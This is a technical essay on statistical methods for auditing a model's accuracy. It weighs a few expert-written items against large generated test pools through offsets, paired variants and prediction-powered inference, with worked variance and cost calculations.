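A few expert-written items can correct a large generated pool if the auditor pairs them with generated items on which the audited model tends to make the same mistakes. Under favourable conditions, pairing could halve the number of expert items an audit needs. Without pairing, the auditor has to assume that the audited model resembles other models. Even an unlimited generated pool may then be worth only a few dozen to a few hundred expert items.

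Here, a pool's worth is the number of expert-written items that would measure the model's score as precisely as the pool does. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a similar measure, effective sample size, which is the number of fully labelled samples a conventional estimate would need to get an equally narrow confidence interval.

A model's offset is its score on generated items minus its score on expert-written ones. If a model gets 93% of the generated items right and 90% of the expert-written ones, its offset is 3 percentage points. The offset reflects the combined effect of every difference between the two kinds of item, such as easier questions, wrong answer keys and generator self-bias. An auditor who knew the offset exactly could subtract it from the model's score on generated items and rely on those items alone.

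If an auditor ignores a 5-point offset and mixes 100 expert items with 9,900 generated ones, the combined score will be 4.95 points too high on average, and adding more generated items won't help. Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, warn that pooling real and synthetic samples without correction often gives badly biased estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes a similar problem in training, where an error remains unless developers discard nearly all the synthetic data.

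### Measuring the offset on the audited model

Giving the audited model both kinds of item to measure its offset directly gains nothing if the two sets are unrelated, because variances add when an auditor adds or subtracts independent scores. For a model with accuracy p, the variance of its score on n random items is p(1 − p)/n, and the typical error is the square root of that variance.

Suppose the auditor has 400 expert items and 10,000 generated ones, and the model gets about 90% of each right. The expert items alone have a variance of 0.09/400, for a typical error of 1.50 points. To use the generated items, the auditor could measure the model's score on half of them and use the other half to estimate the offset:

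corrected score = score on first half − (score on second half − score on expert items)

The variance is now 0.09/5,000 + 0.09/5,000 + 0.09/400, which gives a typical error of 1.62 points. The correction makes the result slightly worse. If the auditor instead uses all 10,000 generated items for both steps, the generated items' score cancels out and only the expert score remains.

This arithmetic agrees with a more general result from Byun and colleagues. Their method uses the relationship between real and synthetic data to combine them, and if the two are unrelated, it is only as precise as using the real data alone.

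### Borrowing the offset from other models

The auditor could instead measure the offset on several public models and subtract their average offset from the audited model's score on the generated items. The auditor would then use the expert items only to calibrate the pool, and the audited model would not need to answer them.

This works if every model has the same offset. If offsets vary between models with a standard deviation of τ, the audited model's own offset will typically differ from the average by τ. A larger generated pool cannot reduce this error. Even if the pool is unlimited and the auditor knows the average offset exactly, the variance is still τ². Setting this equal to the variance of an expert-only test gives the most the pool can be worth:

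worth in expert items = p(1 − p) ÷ τ²

| Spread of offsets (τ) | Model 50% accurate | Model 90% accurate | Model 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 | 36 | 19 |
| 2 points | 625 | 225 | 119 |

These limits are calculated rather than measured. τ would have to be about half a percentage point to match the insurer's 1,600-item audit for a model with a 5% error rate.

Results from earlier studies suggest a much larger spread. The five models Gill and colleagues tested had offsets of 17 to 24 points on DROP and 0 to 14 on CondaQA. The range of five normally distributed values averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so τ is roughly 3 points for DROP and 6 for CondaQA. At 90% accuracy, a pool with the DROP spread would be worth at most about 100 expert items, and one with the CondaQA spread at most about 25. Both estimates of τ are rough. The tests were small, so chance accounts for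 some of the spread, and offsets may vary less among models that already score near 100%.

The auditor also needs many models to estimate τ. If five models show a standard deviation of 2 points, the true value could plausibly be between 1.2 and 5.7 points. At 90% accuracy, the pool could therefore be worth between 27 and about 630 expert items.

Generator self-bias is a more serious problem, because the audited model may not resemble the comparison models. In Xu and colleagues' tests of translation from Bemba into English, Claude wrote and graded one test. Compared with the other two tests, the average rank on that test was 0.43 places worse for Gemini, 0.35 places worse for GPT-4.1 and 0.62 places better for Claude. An auditor who estimated Claude's offset from the other two models would have corrected in the wrong direction. Ranks exaggerate this contrast, since one model can rise only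 if another falls, but Yuan and colleagues also found self-bias in accuracy scores.

Suppose the insurer's model is related to the generator and gains 4 points more from generated items than the comparison models do. If its true error rate is 9%, its corrected error rate would be about 5%. The measured τ would not reflect this extra gain if none of the comparison models were related to the generator. The formula for τ treats the audited model as a random draw from a group of similar models, but that assumption doesn't hold for a model deliberately trained on the generator's output.

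### Pairing each expert item with a variant

A variant is a generated item based on the same original material as an expert item. Pairing a variant with its expert item lets the auditor use the audited model's own answers to correct the score on generated items.

1. The auditor draws a large number of real claims at random.
2. Specialists turn a random sample of n claims into expert items with checked answer keys.
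3. A generator writes a variant of every claim, including the N that the specialists did not use. It might change the names, dates and amounts and supply its own answer key.
4. The committed model answers the expert items and all the variants.
5. The auditor corrects the expert score:

corrected score = expert score + λ × (score on extra variants − score on paired variants)

Suppose the model gets 90% of the expert items right, 88% of their variants and 91% of the extra variants. The expert sample was probably a little harder than average, so the correction raises the model's score by the 3-point gap between the two sets of variants, multiplied by a weight λ. If the model does about equally well on expert items and variants, and there are many extra variants, the best λ is close to ρ, the correlation between the model's results on an expert item and on its variant. With λ at 0.7, the corrected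 score is 90 + 0.7 × 3 = 92.1%.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of this kind of estimate at the best λ. Written for test items, it is

variance = p(1 − p)/n × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

As N grows, the variance falls towards 1 − ρ² times that of the expert items alone. If ρ is 0.7, this factor is 0.51, so about half as many expert items give the same precision. If ρ is 0.3, the number of expert items needed falls by at most 9%. Chen and colleagues show that when both scores are binary (right or wrong), no formula can reduce the variance below this limit in large samples.

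A correlation of 0.7 is demanding. If a model gets 10% of each kind of item wrong, it must also fail the variant 73% of the time when it fails the original, and only 3% of the time when it gets the original right. Byun and colleagues likewise generate each synthetic text from one real text to create such a correlation, but they tested the method on social science data. An auditor would have to check whether the assumption of 0.7 holds for test items.

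Unlike a borrowed offset, this method does not require the audited model to resemble any other. If self-bias raises the model's score on every variant by 4 points, both variant scores rise equally and their difference does not change. Wrong keys cancel out in the same way, so specialists do not need to check the variants, but wrong keys do weaken the correlation. If 4% of the variants' keys are wrong at random, a ρ of 0.7 falls to about 0.57 for a model with 90% accuracy, and the largest possible saving falls from 49% to 33%.

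### Conditions for a valid correction

The extra variants must come from new claims. Writing ten variants of each expert item is easier but does not help, because they contain no information about claims outside the original sample. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) makes a similar point about automatic grading. If automatic scores exist only for the answers that people have graded, the best estimate is the average human grade.

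The paired and extra variants must also go through the same selection. Suppose specialists drop a fifth of their drafts, mostly because the claims are confusing, and the model gets 20% of the variants of the dropped claims wrong but only 5% of the others. The extra variants still include those of the dropped claims, so their error rate is 8%, compared with 5% for the surviving pairs. With λ at 0.7, the correction adds 2.1 points, so an honest insurer with a 5% error rate would have a corrected rate of 7.1% and probably fail the 1,600-item audit, which allows 6.75%. The specialists should therefore repair faulty drafts instead of dropping them, or the auditor should apply the same automatic filter to every claim.

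Reusing old variants as the extra ones is unsafe. If the insurer has already seen them, its model can answer them all correctly while still making mistakes on the new pairs. With λ at 0.7, a model with a 9% error rate would then have a corrected error rate of only about 2.7%. Generated items, like expert-written ones, can therefore be used only once, but they cost little to replace.

A variant can also reveal its original. If an auditor uses the variants in March and saves the expert items for June, the insurer can train on the March variants and learn most of what it needs for June. Changing more details would protect the originals better but would also lower the correlation and therefore the saving. It is safest to retire both items in a pair together. The auditor should also generate the variants after the insurer has committed, or on its own computers, so that no hosted model exposes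 the expert items early.

When an audit has no stock of real cases, the auditor could draw topics from a list, have a generator write a task on each, and have specialists write tasks on some of them. But two tasks on the same topic may have little else in common. If the correlation is only 0.3, as in the earlier example of several questions about one claim file, the saving is again at most 9%.

### Saving on grading instead of writing

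The formula for paired variants comes from prediction-powered inference, a method named in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The method is usually used to reduce the amount of human grading that real inputs need. An automatic grader scores every answer, people grade a random sample, and the difference between the human and automatic grades in that sample corrects the automatic average. The inputs that people don't grade must come from the same population as those they do, so the method does not make a generator's invented claims representative of real ones.

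This may suit the insurer better than variants do. The auditor could collect 10,000 real claims, have a language model write a provisional key for each, and pay specialists to decide only some of them. The insurer's model would then have two scores on each of those claims, one against the provisional key and one against the specialists' decision. Because both scores are for the same claim, they should be more closely correlated than scores on an original and a rewritten copy. If the provisional keys and the insurer's model each have a 5% error rate and their mistakes are unrelated, the correlation is about 0.67 and the auditor needs about 45% fewer expert decisions. The reduction is smaller if the two models make the same mistakes, but the specialists' sample still corrects the bias.

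A better grader saves more expert labels, but the graders available for the strongest models are often no better than the models they grade. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no correction can then reduce the number of expert labels by more than half, and they found even smaller savings in their experiments. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) suggests training the grader further on existing human grades so that its grades correlate more closely with human ones.

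*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studied six sets of machine translations with human scores. The average correlation between automatic and human scores for a single system ranged from 0.27 to 0.43. Squaring these averages suggests savings in human annotation of about 7% to 18%. For differences between two systems, the correlations were 0.17 to 0.25, which suggests savings of 3% to 6%. These averages include weak automatic measures, and better measures save more.

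Correction was still worthwhile because it also made confidence intervals more reliable. When Gao and colleagues used only one language-model grader's scores, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based only on human scores.

The auditor can get much of the same benefit by using automatic scores to choose which answers people grade. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) found that grouping the data first can make the corrected estimates considerably more precise. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) then separated the effect of grouping from that of correction.

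On three datasets of human preferences between AI responses, correction without grouping reduced the mean squared error by about 4% to 38%. Like the variance, this error is inversely proportional to the number of human grades, so these figures are roughly the share of grading saved. Liu and colleagues then sorted the responses into ten groups by automatic score and had people grade the same proportion of each. With this grouping, even the best fixed correction reduced the remaining error by only 1% to 5% on those three datasets and a fourth, which tested whether cited evidence supported the answers.

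It is riskier to collect more human grades from groups where the automatic grader's confidence appears low and fewer where it appears high. For the 19 systems in the fourth dataset, the effect on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the grader rated the answers in its top group as almost certain to be supported, so the method cut the number of human grades there from 25 to 5, but people judged only 77% of those answers to be supported.

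These methods also make the risk of a wrong result harder to control. Gao and colleagues' simulations show that the standard test can give too many false positives when there are few human labels. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, early human grades determined which answers people graded next, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. An auditor who wants a one-in-a-thousand risk of a wrong result should check the method by simulation and buy extra expert items if necessary.

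### A priced mixed pool

Suppose the auditor wants the precision of the insurer's 1,600-item audit, which costs about $330,000 at $206 per expert item. The auditor writes one variant for each expert item and 10,000 extra variants, at an assumed $2 each, including the work of obtaining the claim. Specialists repair every faulty draft, at the same average cost of $206. The variance formula gives these totals.

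| Correlation (ρ) | Expert items | Cost of expert items | Cost of variants | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,475 | $304,000 | $23,000 | $327,000 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1,245 | $256,000 | $22,000 | $279,000 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 880 | $181,000 | $22,000 | $203,000 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 348 | $72,000 | $21,000 | $92,000 | 72% |

At a correlation of 0.7, the auditor saves about $127,000 per audit, or roughly $500,000 a year with quarterly audits, but the insurer has to prove 11,760 answers instead of 1,600. For a random forest as small as South and colleagues', proving them one after another would take about 10 hours instead of 80 minutes.

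The auditor has to decide how many expert items to buy before it knows the correlation for the audited model. If it buys 880 and the correlation is 0.5, the audit will be only as precise as one that uses about 1,140 expert items alone. A trial on public models would give a first estimate of the correlation, but the insurer's model may behave differently. The auditor should therefore keep some expert items in reserve and decide in advance how low the correlation must be before it uses them.
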